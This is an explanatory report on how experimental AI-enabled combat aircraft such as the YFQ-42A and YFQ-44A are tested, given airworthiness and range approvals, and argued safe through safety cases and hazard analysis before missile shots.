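# Testing and Certifying Experimental AI Combat Aircraft Before Live-Weapons Trials

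## What an autonomous combat aircraft is and which approvals it needs

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed military aircraft designed to carry weapons, whose software makes some flight or tactical decisions without moment-to-moment human control. Air forces want such aircraft mainly to accompany crewed fighters and carry extra missiles and sensors into places where a commander would hesitate to send a pilot. Several types now exist, and some have fired missiles over test ranges. Before an aircraft can do so, several separate authorities must give permission, and each assesses a different aspect of the aircraft.

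The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is buying semi-autonomous jets to fly with crewed fighters. Its two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which followed that October. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that both have launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat in Australia and first sent it to an operational base, RAAF Tindal, in June 2025, according to Aviation Week (2025). Turkey's equivalent is the Kizilelma, a jet from the drone maker Baykar. The X-62A, a modified F-16 in which the US Air Force tests experimental software, differs from all of these because it carries a crew, who monitor safety.

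### The layers of the aircraft

The airframe, with its engine and control surfaces, is the most conventional part of the aircraft. Flight control software keeps it stable and carries out commanded manoeuvres. Mission autonomy is separate software that decides where to go and what to do, and sends commands to the flight control software. The weapon system consists of the missile, the rail or bay that holds it, and the electronics that arm and release it. Data links connect the aircraft to people at a ground station or, as the Air Force plans for CCA, in the cockpit of a nearby fighter.

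In the CCA programme the mission autonomy does not come from the aircraft makers. Collins Aerospace supplies it for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software for CCAs* (2026). General Atomics and Anduril then have to make it work with the flight software, as Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* explains. (Companies often speak of "flight autonomy", meaning the software that takes off, lands and follows a set path. It belongs with the flight control software, since it follows a path that someone or something else has chosen.)

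In a February 2026 test, Collins's Sidekick software controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it instructions. General Atomics did not list them, but to trace one through the layers, suppose it was to patrol around a certain point. The ground station encodes the request, and the data link carries it to the aircraft. The mission autonomy software works out a route, perhaps around a no-fly zone, and turns it into headings, heights and speeds. The flight control software uses these to adjust the control surfaces and throttle many times a second until the aircraft is where it should be. Sensors feed position and speed back to the software, and the link returns a status report to the operator.

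Each handover can fail on its own. Flight control software can work well and still hold the aircraft steady on the wrong course, and a sensible plan fails if it requires a turn that the airframe cannot make. A command to fire takes a different branch, from the data link to the weapon system, and it requires release consent, the deliberate human action without which the weapon system cannot release or fire anything. The US Air Force checked this branch separately. According to its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the YFQ-44A first flew with inert missiles so that engineers could see how it handled, and the team then tested the link between aircraft and weapon in a simulated environment before anyone fired a missile.

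### How much the software decides, and how it learned to

A person on the ground works the flight controls of a remotely piloted aircraft. Armed drones of this kind have existed for more than twenty years. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) contrasts them with the YFQ-44A's first missile launch in July 2026. Software searched for the target and computed an intercept course, a human supervisor gave the order to fire, and the computer released the missile. In semi-autonomous operation like this, a person sets the task and keeps certain decisions, and software does the rest. A strictly autonomous aircraft would carry out the task with no further human decision.

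These labels fit single functions better than whole aircraft. In its statement on the July shot, the US Air Force promised that CCA will not employ weapons autonomously. In the same statement, a general praised the aircraft for executing the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two remarks are compatible if the decision to fire and the sequence that follows it are separate functions.

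Rule-based software follows instructions that engineers wrote, while a learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training. Interviewed for Prince's *The AI Test Force*, Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, dated the first rule-based autopilots to the 1910s and compared such software to a car's cruise control. Writing rules for driving through downtown New York, with its jaywalkers and stray cyclists, is far harder, and engineers turn to machine learning for this sort of problem. Valpiani worried that people find the resulting algorithms hard to scrutinise and that the same request made twice can produce different outcomes. Once training has finished, a network will usually give the same output for exactly the same input, but inputs never repeat exactly in flight, and a slightly different speed or angle may lead the aircraft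 to perform a different manoeuvre.

The two distinctions are independent. A remotely piloted drone may use a learned network to pick out vehicles in a camera image, and an aircraft could fly an entire mission alone on hand-written rules. Many current aircraft mix learned and rule-based parts, and it is often unclear from public sources which parts are learned. In a release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Shield AI advertises that its software can reroute around no-fly zones and respond to unexpected conditions, but a programmer could write a route planner entirely as rules. It can also be unclear which software an aircraft used. New Atlas credits the July engagement to Anduril's Lattice, but the Air Force had named Shield AI as the YFQ-44A's mission autonomy supplier five months earlier, and the Air Force's own account of the shot names no software. Headlines about missiles fired by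 "AI" jets therefore deserve some caution.

### Testing, clearance, certification and qualification

Press reports use these four words almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what an aircraft has achieved.

Testing means flying the aircraft, or running its software on the ground, to collect data. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), distinguishes testing from evaluation, in which analysts compare actual with expected performance to inform a decision.

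Clearance is permission to do a stated thing within stated limits.

Certification is a formal finding that a design meets an agreed set of criteria. For an American military aircraft, this set is called the certification basis. US Air Force guidance defines it as the approved criteria, standards, methods of compliance and exemptions for a particular air system. Engineers usually derive it from MIL-HDBK-516, a Department of Defense handbook.

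Qualification mostly concerns parts. A manufacturer shows that an actuator or a battery still meets its specification after heat, cold and vibration. The armed forces also use the word for people, such as a qualified drone operator.

A prototype might therefore carry a fully qualified missile and be cleared for this week's flights but still have no certificate. Its test flights would gather the data needed for one.

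The US Air Force bulletin *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022) describes two documents. A Military Type Certificate goes to a design that substantially complies with its certification basis. A Military Flight Release covers a design that does not, as is usually the case for an experimental aircraft. A developmental flight test needs a release even if the basic aircraft already holds a certificate. The release expires on a set date or after a stated event, and its restrictions typically limit the aircraft to approved test plans, pilot familiarisation and ferry flights in support of the tests. For an uncrewed aircraft, it covers the control station as well as the air vehicle. The Air Force reissued the instruction behind the bulletin in June 2025. The Air Force Test Center's *Airworthiness* (2025), a memorandum that adapts local rules to the new version, still relies on flight releases for aircraft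 modified for specific tests.

An aircraft whose design does not meet the criteria can be allowed to fly if restrictions make the risk tolerable. For example, an engine of unproven reliability poses a much smaller risk over an empty stretch of the Mojave Desert than over a town. The approval covers only the configuration, use and place for which the authority gave it. Under the 2022 bulletin, a change to the configuration, the restrictions, the intended use or the accepted risks requires a new approval, and the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024) counts software changes as modifications.

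This complicates one of the main ambitions of the CCA programme, which is to put better algorithms on the same jet quickly, whoever wrote them. Both mission autonomy packages use a government-owned interface standard, and the US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents the result as evidence that mission software need not be tied to a particular airframe. The standard makes it easier for engineers to swap the software, but somebody still has to decide how much of the earlier approval remains valid afterwards.

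### The approvals before a live shot

A prototype needs five kinds of approval before it fires a missile. A programme works on several of them at once, but this is the usual logical order, with the question that each one answers:

1. Airworthiness approval: can this configuration take off, fly and land safely within its stated limits?
2. Test safety review: what extra hazards does this particular test create, and has the team controlled them well enough?
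3. Range safety approval: if the aircraft or the missile goes astray, will people and property outside the hazard area be safe?
4. Weapons safety approval: can crews load, carry and launch this weapon without it igniting, arming or exploding at the wrong moment?
5. Legal and policy review: is the weapon lawful, and does the human control over it satisfy government policy?

The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) requires an airworthiness approval before flight, and the Department of the Air Force repeats the rule in its own policy of April 2025. The departmental policy defines an "air system" to include the control station, the communications and any weapons that the aircraft will employ, so a team cannot add a missile and treat the aircraft as unchanged. With no pilot aboard, the risk of losing aircrew may no longer apply. Risks to people on the ground, to property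 and to the environment remain, and an appropriate authority must accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after mitigation. In urgent cases where a timely assessment is impossible, the policy still allows commanders to conduct missions with practical measures to reduce the risk.

A test safety review starts from what the team plans to do that day, because an aircraft that is airworthy in level flight may still be hazardous the first time it drops something from its weapons bay. Under the rules of the Air Force Test Center (2022), independent reviewers examine the hazards that the test team has identified, assess the proposed precautions, and confirm or change the team's risk level. Riskier tests need approval from someone more senior. The rules also caution staff against assuming that a test is safe because a board has approved it. Since 2024, the Department of the Air Force's written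 policy has also separated design risks from test risks. Acquisition officials accept the risks inherent in the design once, before first flight, and the test organisation's chain of command handles the risks of testing.

Range safety approval comes from the owner of the range where the test takes place, so a programme that changes ranges has to satisfy a new owner. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025), the guide for testers at Edwards Air Force Base in California, covers range safety under its own heading within test planning. A range owner's authority can be broad. At its space launch ranges, Space Systems Command sets the required approvals for all activities from or onto the range, including aircraft tests. The 412th Test Wing, from Edwards, worked on the YFQ-44A's shot, whereas General Atomics fired its missile at the Navy's China Lake range, as Airforce Technology's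 *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1901A*, a standard for the systems that ignite rocket and missile motors, requires a service safety review board to review new designs and new applications of designs that a board has already approved. On a plain reading, putting an AIM-120, a missile already in service, on a new kind of launch aircraft could be such an application. The effects of carrying the missile also need testing. FlightGlobal's *USAF begins weapons integration on Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype* (2026) reports that General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told an audience in February 2026 that the flights with inert missiles were meant to check structural performance, flight characteristics and safe separation.

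Military lawyers examine whether a weapon complies with the law of war. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, also requires a senior-level review for some systems.

### Developmental testing, operational testing and "live fire"

The missile shots so far are part of developmental testing, which checks whether the system works as designed and is safe. Operational testing checks whether military users can use it effectively in realistic conditions. According to the National Academies, the Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in these two distinct phases. A system is ready for service once it passes operational testing, and goes back to developmental testing if it fails. The committee concluded that this sequence does not work for AI, because a deployed model will meet conditions that were not in its training data, and after engineers retrain it,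 it needs testing again under both the old conditions and the new ones.

The CCA programme already blurs the line between developmental and operational testing. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (Aerotech News, 2025) describes developmental testing by the companies, independent evaluation at Edwards and operational assessment by an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada as parts of one campaign. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June 2026, a month before the first of them fired a missile. In effect, the service was betting that the remaining tests would reveal no fundamental problems.

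"Live fire" is an ambiguous term. The Air Force used it for the YFQ-44A's July shot, yet a spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert and the target digital, existing only as data. The missile did leave the aircraft under its own power, so "inert" presumably describes the warhead and not the motor. New Atlas nevertheless called it a live missile. The YFQ-42A's shot in November was also at a digital target, Indian Defense News reports. Such a shot can show that the missile separates cleanly, that its motor ignites and that the commands get through, but not that the missile would have destroyed a real aircraft. Photographs sometimes help because blue bands on the body mark an inert training round, FlightGlobal notes, and yellow markings a high-explosive one.

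"Live-fire test" also has a legal meaning in the US. Section 4172 of Title 10 of the US Code requires survivability and lethality testing of certain major systems and munitions before full-scale production, which the Department of Defense calls live fire test and evaluation. Testers shoot at the system, or parts of it, with munitions like those an enemy would use to learn how vulnerable it is. They also fire munitions at realistic targets to learn how lethal those munitions are. An aircraft can complete what a press release calls a "live-fire test" before any of the testing covered by the statute has begun.

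## The safety case and the hazards it must cover

With every approval granted, someone must still judge whether the separate findings together show that the shot is safe. For this, British military aviation uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

A safety case has a claim, evidence, an argument and a context. The claim might be that an aircraft is safe to fly over a certain range. The evidence includes test results, analyses and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the context is the set of conditions under which the claim holds, such as the software version, the airspace and the weather.

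A safety case must explain why the evidence shows that an aircraft is safe, so a checklist of standards or a long test report is not enough. A completed checklist shows that a design follows accepted rules, but engineers wrote most of those rules for earlier aircraft, and a new aircraft can satisfy them all and still have a hazard that none of them covers. A test report records what happened on particular flights. Forty good flights at 20,000 feet may or may not be a reason to expect a good flight at 5,000 feet with a missile attached, and the safety case has to argue which is true. *RA 1205*, the UK Military Aviation Authority's rule on safety cases, describes evidence without argument as "unexplained and therefore meaningless", however much of it there is.

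### Where the rules require one

The Military Aviation Authority regulates British military flying. Issue 8 of its rule on safety cases requires one for every aircraft on the UK Military Aircraft Register, or destined for it, except the lowest-risk classes of drone. Work on the case should begin while the aircraft is still a concept, and one named person owns the case at any time. The owner reviews it at least once a year and after events such as a design change, an accident or a new kind of use. For an aircraft that is flying, the owner signs a statement that every risk to life is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British safety law roughly means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

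Development flying needs a different safety case from an aircraft in service. The in-service case might have to cover any qualified crew, anywhere in the world, in poor weather. The Military Aviation Authority suggests that the argument for a trial may rest on the competence of the trials staff, the tightly controlled environment and the approval process for each test. A safety case for a missile shot over an empty range therefore provides little evidence about whether a squadron could safely fly the same jet.

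The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, adds duties for any system that contains AI. Teams must analyse the hazards the AI introduces, including the ways training data can be wrong, and report new hazards to the engineers responsible for the whole system. They must also demonstrate safe behaviour when the AI receives inputs from outside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for.

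The policy also explains why it is hard to make a safety case for learned software. In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement down to the code that fulfils it, and back up again. With machine learning, the trace often breaks at the most detailed level because nobody wrote a rule there. Where this and similar gaps leave too much risk, the ministry instructs that "AI must not be adopted". Its cover note is less strict, calling the policy an aiming point because many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. Teams that cannot yet comply are told to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The ministry also promised a review at least every two years, which made one due by late 2026.

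The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment subject to MRP design* (2025) gives more specific advice for aircraft. It recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, with safety monitors built by traditional methods to limit what the whole system can do.

The United States has no equivalent general requirement for its military aircraft. Its programmes follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers list the hazards, rate the risk of each, choose measures to reduce it, verify that those measures work and obtain a signature for whatever risk remains. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 of September 2023 as the current version. Slides presented in 2024 to NDIA, an American defence industry association, reported 62 gaps in the standard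 and a plan to replace it with MIL-STD-882F if the responsible bodies approved.

This process produces a log that records the history of each hazard. An unresolved hazard is harder to lose in such a log than in a long essay, but the people who write the entries don't have to explain how the safeguards work together. The closest American document to a safety case is the Safety Assessment Report, an optional task that a programme can include in a contract.

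### The argument for one live shot

A safety case for a single missile shot could use seven premises to support the claim that firing this weapon from this aircraft on this range today is acceptably safe.

1. The aircraft is fit to fly within stated limits.
2. The learned controller has behaved as predicted at each earlier stage.
3. Unsafe commands are blocked.
4. Losing the data link leads to known, safe behaviour.
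5. If all else fails, neither aircraft nor weapon leaves the hazard area.
6. No weapon can be released without an authorised human's action.
7. The team will notice and stop unexpected behaviour in time.

An American programme need not write its reasoning down in this form, but its reviewers have to satisfy themselves on much the same points.

The claim is limited to "today" because conditions can change. An overnight software update could undermine premise 2, because the controller on board would no longer be the one that behaved as predicted last week. A fishing boat inside the hazard area would defeat the claim even if all the equipment worked. The corresponding idea in the American standard is "event risk", the risk of a hazard for a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test.

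The premises also protect different things. If premise 5 were certain, people outside the hazard area would be safe however badly the learned controller flew, but the aircraft and any crewed fighter flying beside it might still be lost. Premises 1 and 2 make trouble less likely, while premises 3, 4 and 7 concern what happens once it starts. Premise 6 is somewhat separate, because an aircraft can fly faultlessly and still release a missile that nobody ordered.

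### Rating a hazard and accepting the risk

Under MIL-STD-882E, a hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, an event that causes death, injury or damage. Risk combines how bad the mishap could be with how likely it is. A Catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or, in the 2012 text, a loss of at least $10 million. A jet in the CCA class is likely to cost more than that, so its loss could be Catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. Critical mishaps include those that could cause permanent partial disability or a loss between $1 million and $10 million. The Marginal and Negligible categories cover lesser harm.

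The standard describes five levels of likelihood in words, from Frequent to Improbable, and adds a sixth for hazards that engineers have removed. The matrix assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and likelihood.

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
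| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Under the Department of Defense's acquisition rules, the level of a risk determines who must accept it before anyone is exposed to it. The service's senior acquisition executive accepts High risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager can accept Medium and Low ones. Representatives of the people who would be exposed must also agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

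Organisations can tailor the matrix with formal approval, so the same risk label may mean different things in different places. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a US Air Force test organisation, classes the standard's Serious risks as Medium, which a group or division head can accept. The complex's commander accepts High risks.

The standard treats software separately because engineers cannot dependably estimate how often a new program will fail. It sorts each software function into a control category based on how much authority the function has and how easily something else can intervene. It combines this category with the severity of the worst mishap to set the amount of analysis and testing, or "level of rigor". For functions that could contribute to a Catastrophic mishap, the scheme works as follows.

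| Control category | What the software can do | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no planned way to intervene in time | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but independent safeguards have time to act | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent safeguards | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth |
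| Influential | Supplies information that an operator uses in decisions | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| No safety impact | Has no authority over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | No safety-specific work after the initial assessment |

"Semi-autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in descriptions of CCA, because it applies to one function at a time. A programme that skips the work required in the top two rows must treat the gap as a High risk. This is a problem for a neural network because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set in training. An engineer can inspect the code that runs the network, but can learn little about what the aircraft will do from reading those numbers.

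### One hazard worked through

Suppose an uncrewed jet carries one AIM-120 around an oval pattern over a range. On one long leg, its nose points at the target area. On the way back, it turns through a heading that faces the range boundary, and the missile could reach people on the other side. The hazard is that a release signal could get to the missile during this turn. Possible causes include a wiring fault, a mission autonomy command sent in the wrong phase of flight, and an operator whose display lags behind the aircraft.

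The severity is Catastrophic even with an inert warhead, because an object weighing around 150 kilograms and falling at high speed can kill on impact. A prototype has no service record, so a cautious team might begin with a probability of Occasional, which gives a rating of 1C, a High risk.

The standard ranks types of remedy by effectiveness, starting with removing the hazard. On an early flight, the team can do this by carrying a dummy missile without a motor. The dummy could still fall off, but that is a separate hazard with a much smaller danger area. A live shot needs a motor, so the next option is to change the design of the test. The team could reverse the direction of the oval so that the aircraft turns away from the boundary, or move the pattern further inside the range.

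Engineered devices rank next. An interlock outside the mission autonomy software could keep the firing circuit open unless the aircraft is inside an approved box and on an approved heading. Warnings rank lower, such as a light at the ground station that shows when the circuit is live. Procedures and training rank last, such as a rule that the operator makes the weapon safe before every turn. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone where a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical.

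The interlock also changes the software's control category. Mission autonomy that could fire the missile by itself, with nothing able to stop it in time, would be classed as autonomous. If it can only request a shot, which a person and an independent circuit must complete, it may qualify as redundant fault tolerant, and the standard no longer requires analysis of its code. The safety case then depends on the interlock, which is small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly.

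Once the team has verified these measures, it rates the hazard again. If it judges the probability to be Remote, the risk is Serious and a programme executive officer must accept it. If it chooses Improbable, which the standard describes as generally less than one in a million, the risk is Medium and the programme manager can accept it. The team usually works for the programme manager, so its choice of rating determines whether its own manager can accept the risk.

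### Unsafe commands from parts that work

Much traditional hazard analysis starts with the failure of a component and traces the consequences. But in the turning example, the jet could fire towards the boundary even if every part works. The operator sees the aircraft on the correct heading and gives consent, but the message arrives two seconds late, after the turn has begun.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, is designed to find such cases. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the people, and mark each command and each piece of feedback. For every command they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

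- someone or something gives it in the wrong circumstances;
- nobody gives it when the situation requires it;
- it comes too early or too late;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

The delayed consent is a timing problem. After identifying it, analysts look for scenarios that could cause it and write requirements to prevent them. One requirement might be that the aircraft rejects any consent message older than half a second.

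*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to apply the method to a learned controller combined with run-time assurance, a simpler trusted system that overrides the controller before it breaks a safety limit. It examined a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader while the run-time assurance system prevented collisions and kept the wingman inside a geofence. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot aboard. The test would involve no weapons or adversary, and the aircraft would fly only by day and in clear weather.

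The team listed five kinds of loss, from death or injury to a failed mission, and six hazards:

- flying too close to another aircraft or the ground;
- losing control;
- leaving the permitted airspace;
- manoeuvring so hard that it harms the pilot or the structure;
- losing the test data;
- failing to carry out the planned operation.

The unsafe actions were often mundane, such as the leader transmitting a wrong position or none at all. The leader must therefore check its sensors and mark doubtful values as invalid. The wingman must independently check whether each value is plausible and follow a contingency plan if the error is too large. All parts of a position report must come from the same instant, and the wingman must tolerate small delays.

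The run-time assurance system could fail by letting a dangerous command through or by intervening when nothing was wrong. It could also prevent a collision with a manoeuvre violent enough to injure the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues required it to correct commands that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of the airspace, to stay within the limits of the airframe and the crew, and to act only when necessary. They left the designers to set acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms.

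The analysis also changed the design before anyone had built it. The team added several feedback signals to the diagram. They added a check of the starting position after realising that the pilot might start a test point so close to the geofence that no manoeuvre could keep the aircraft inside. They decided that any change to the geofence in flight should happen while the safety pilot has control.

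Many of these remedies depend on the safety pilot. If the run-time assurance system fails, control switches automatically to the pilot. If a stray aircraft approaches, the pilot takes over. The pilot also watches for "soft" violations that the automatic system ignores, such as lingering in the leader's jet wash. A CCA has nobody aboard, so each requirement that relies on the pilot taking control needs a substitute, whether that is a remote operator, a preset manoeuvre or deliberate destruction of the aircraft. The study also assumes that the pilots or the ground crew will detect any conditions outside the plan. This assumption is close to premise 7 (that the team will notice trouble in time) and needs supporting evidence for a live shot.

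### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Leveson has been a prominent critic of safety cases. In a 2011 paper, she argued that they invite confirmation bias because engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She thought engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe instead.

Her best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. He found that careful work would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. A later notice from the Military Aviation Authority recalled that he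 also criticised the length and language of the ministry's safety cases and the lack of operator involvement in them.

The current British rules are partly a response to this. Under RA 1205, a system counts as unsafe until someone has proved it safe, and people should challenge every claim, argument and piece of evidence. Before the aircraft joins the active register, a competent independent assessor who is free from undue commercial, peer or rank pressure must examine the case. The regulator also reviews it. In its 2025 notice on AI, the Military Aviation Authority also calls for continued monitoring for counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system is less safe than its owner believes.

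These rules are sensible, but their effect depends on how people apply them. Ten years after Haddon-Cave's review, the Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) acknowledged that the teams buying the equipment often still led the safety case work, which could remain centred on the equipment. The current rule also has a weakness, because after the initial independent assessment it leaves the annual checks mainly to the person who owns the case. If the context changes, the owner "must strongly consider" bringing in outsiders again but does not have to. An experimental jet that receives new software every few weeks could become very different from the aircraft the independent assessor examined.

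STPA is a useful corrective because analysts begin with the unsafe actions. It can be used alongside the safety case. Hobbs and colleagues were using their results to build an assurance case, a broader term for the same kind of argument. An independent reviewer of a live shot could do something similar by trying to refute each of the seven premises.

### Premises that fail together

Several of the seven premises can depend on the same piece of equipment, so they may not provide seven independent layers of protection. The run-time geofence, the lost-link route and the decision to terminate the flight all rely on knowing the aircraft's position. If they all use the same satellite navigation receiver, a fault in that receiver can invalidate premises 3, 4 and 5 at once.

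Safeguards that rely on the same data can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose three safeguards each fail on one occasion in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one occasion in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if all three rely on the same position data, and an error in that data disables them all on one occasion in a thousand, the chance of a joint failure is at least one in a thousand, which is at least a thousand times higher.

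The Have Leash study lists 14 "common cause scenarios", in which one problem can lead to several hazards. Hobbs and colleagues linked the loss of GPS to three of their six hazards and a pilot in poor condition to five. A malicious actor who gained control of the aircraft could cause all six.

Engineers can respond by giving the safeguards separate sensors, power supplies and software, and by having the range track the aircraft with its own radar. Doing this everywhere is expensive, and hidden links remain possible, for example when two suppliers use the same software library. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the safeguards are independent. This objection seems more serious than the one about bias, because even an honest team can wrongly assume independence.

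### Probabilities for learned software

The last objection is that no flight-test programme can directly show that a learned controller's worst failure is Improbable, a rating that implies a chance of less than about one in a million. If a controller completes *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with the results, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million flawless trials. Twenty flawless flights rule out only failure rates above about 14%. These figures also assume that the trials resemble the real event and that nobody changes the software in between.

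Simulation can supply many more trials, but the results depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the aircraft and its surroundings. The Military Aviation Authority accepts that nobody can test every foreseeable condition. It asks for every risk estimate in the safety case to include its uncertainty, and advises developers to assume that anomalous behaviour is possible and design for it.

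That advice suggests a better argument for a live shot. The team can assume that the learned controller will at some point issue the worst command available to it, then show that the run-time limits, the flight termination system and the release controls would contain the result. This argument doesn't require knowing how often the controller goes wrong, but the safeguards must be simple enough to test thoroughly and separate enough not to fail with the controller. Premise 2, the controller's good record in earlier trials, then matters mainly for protecting the aircraft and the test programme, and the safety of people outside the hazard area does not depend on it.

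## Airworthiness clearance for aircraft with learned software

Premise 1 of the argument for a live shot is that the aircraft is fit to fly within stated limits. Engineers can support most of this premise with methods long used on crewed jets. Those methods work badly on learned software, so programmes usually try to design the aircraft so that its fitness to fly does not depend on what that software does.

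### How an experimental aircraft gets its clearance

The programme and the airworthiness authority begin by agreeing the certification basis, the set of criteria that the design should meet. In civil aviation the aircraft's category largely fixes these criteria, but a military basis is "bespoke" for each type and role, according to the European Defence Agency's *EMACC Guidebook*. American programmes have for years taken their criteria from MIL-HDBK-516C, the 2014 edition of the Department of Defense's handbook, which covers structures, propulsion, software, weapons carriage and many other areas. Engineers drop the criteria that do not apply. For each of the others, they agree a standard and a method of showing that the design meets it, such as analysis, a ground test or a flight test.

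A new edition of the airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, came out on 29 May 2026. It separates the checks a team needs before flight testing from those that can wait, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), a notice from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. That should help experimental programmes, which must decide early how much evidence is enough for a first flight.

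NATO countries can also start from STANAG 4671, a set of airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms. It adapts European civil rules for light aeroplanes to drones that share airspace with other traffic. Its first edition, from 2009, excluded the carriage and release of weapons and flight that the crew cannot predict. A combat aircraft with learned software may involve both, so its designers would have to find or write other criteria for them.

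Engineers then collect their evidence in a compliance report, where they also record each criterion the design does not meet and the resulting hazard. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) requires the programme to resolve these hazards or have the right official accept the risk before approval. For example, if nobody has shown that a jet's engine can restart in flight, engineers record that gap and the hazard, a total loss of thrust. The authority might then limit the jet to flying within gliding distance of a dry lake bed. If engineers later demonstrate a restart, they can ask the authority to remove the limit.

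An experimental aircraft normally receives a Military Flight Release. US Air Force rules also allow a Special Military Flight Release for an aircraft whose compliance with a full certification basis has not been determined. The airworthiness authority may issue one only as an exception, when a standard assessment is impractical and the military need is compelling. In 2024 the Department of the Air Force described a further route for experiments, in which the rigour of the assessment depends on the amount of available data and the purpose of the flights. Under this route, organisations such as the Air Force Test Center can assess and accept the risk themselves. This saves time, but it means that the same chain of command runs the experiment and judges its risk.

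An aircraft may receive a flight release because engineers have checked nearly everything, or because it will fly only over unpopulated ground. The restrictions attached to a release are therefore usually more informative than the clearance itself.

### When the people at risk are outside the aircraft

Some airworthiness criteria, such as those for ejection seats and cabin pressure, serve no purpose when nobody is aboard. *Tailoring an Airworthiness Document to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes a three-stage method for identifying which statements in MIL-HDBK-516C are relevant to uncrewed aircraft. This needs care because a criterion written to protect a pilot, such as one meant to keep a wing from breaking off, may also protect people on the ground.

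The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Airworthiness (AW)* (2020) requires engineers to consider delays, errors and outages in satellite and ground communication networks, even though the networks are not part of the system being assessed. Small drones can have a simplified assessment, as can large ones on test flights if a replacement costs less than $1 million. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is too heavy and too expensive to qualify for either, so it goes through the standard process, much like a crewed fighter.

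In a crewed aircraft, any crash is likely to be classed as catastrophic. For uncrewed aircraft, STANAG 4671 limits that category to outcomes such as uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash that could kill someone. It ranks a forced landing where no one is likely to die one step lower. A design that can reliably crash in a chosen empty place may therefore be acceptable even if it crashes fairly often.

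A rough calculation shows how much the location matters. Multiply the crash rate by the area that the wreckage would hit and by the number of people per square kilometre. For a prototype that crashes once in 1,000 flight hours and scatters debris over 0.001 square kilometres, flying over desert with one person per ten square kilometres gives 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about one death in ten million flight hours. Over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, it would be one in 500. (This assumes that the wreckage kills everyone in the area and that nobody has shelter.)

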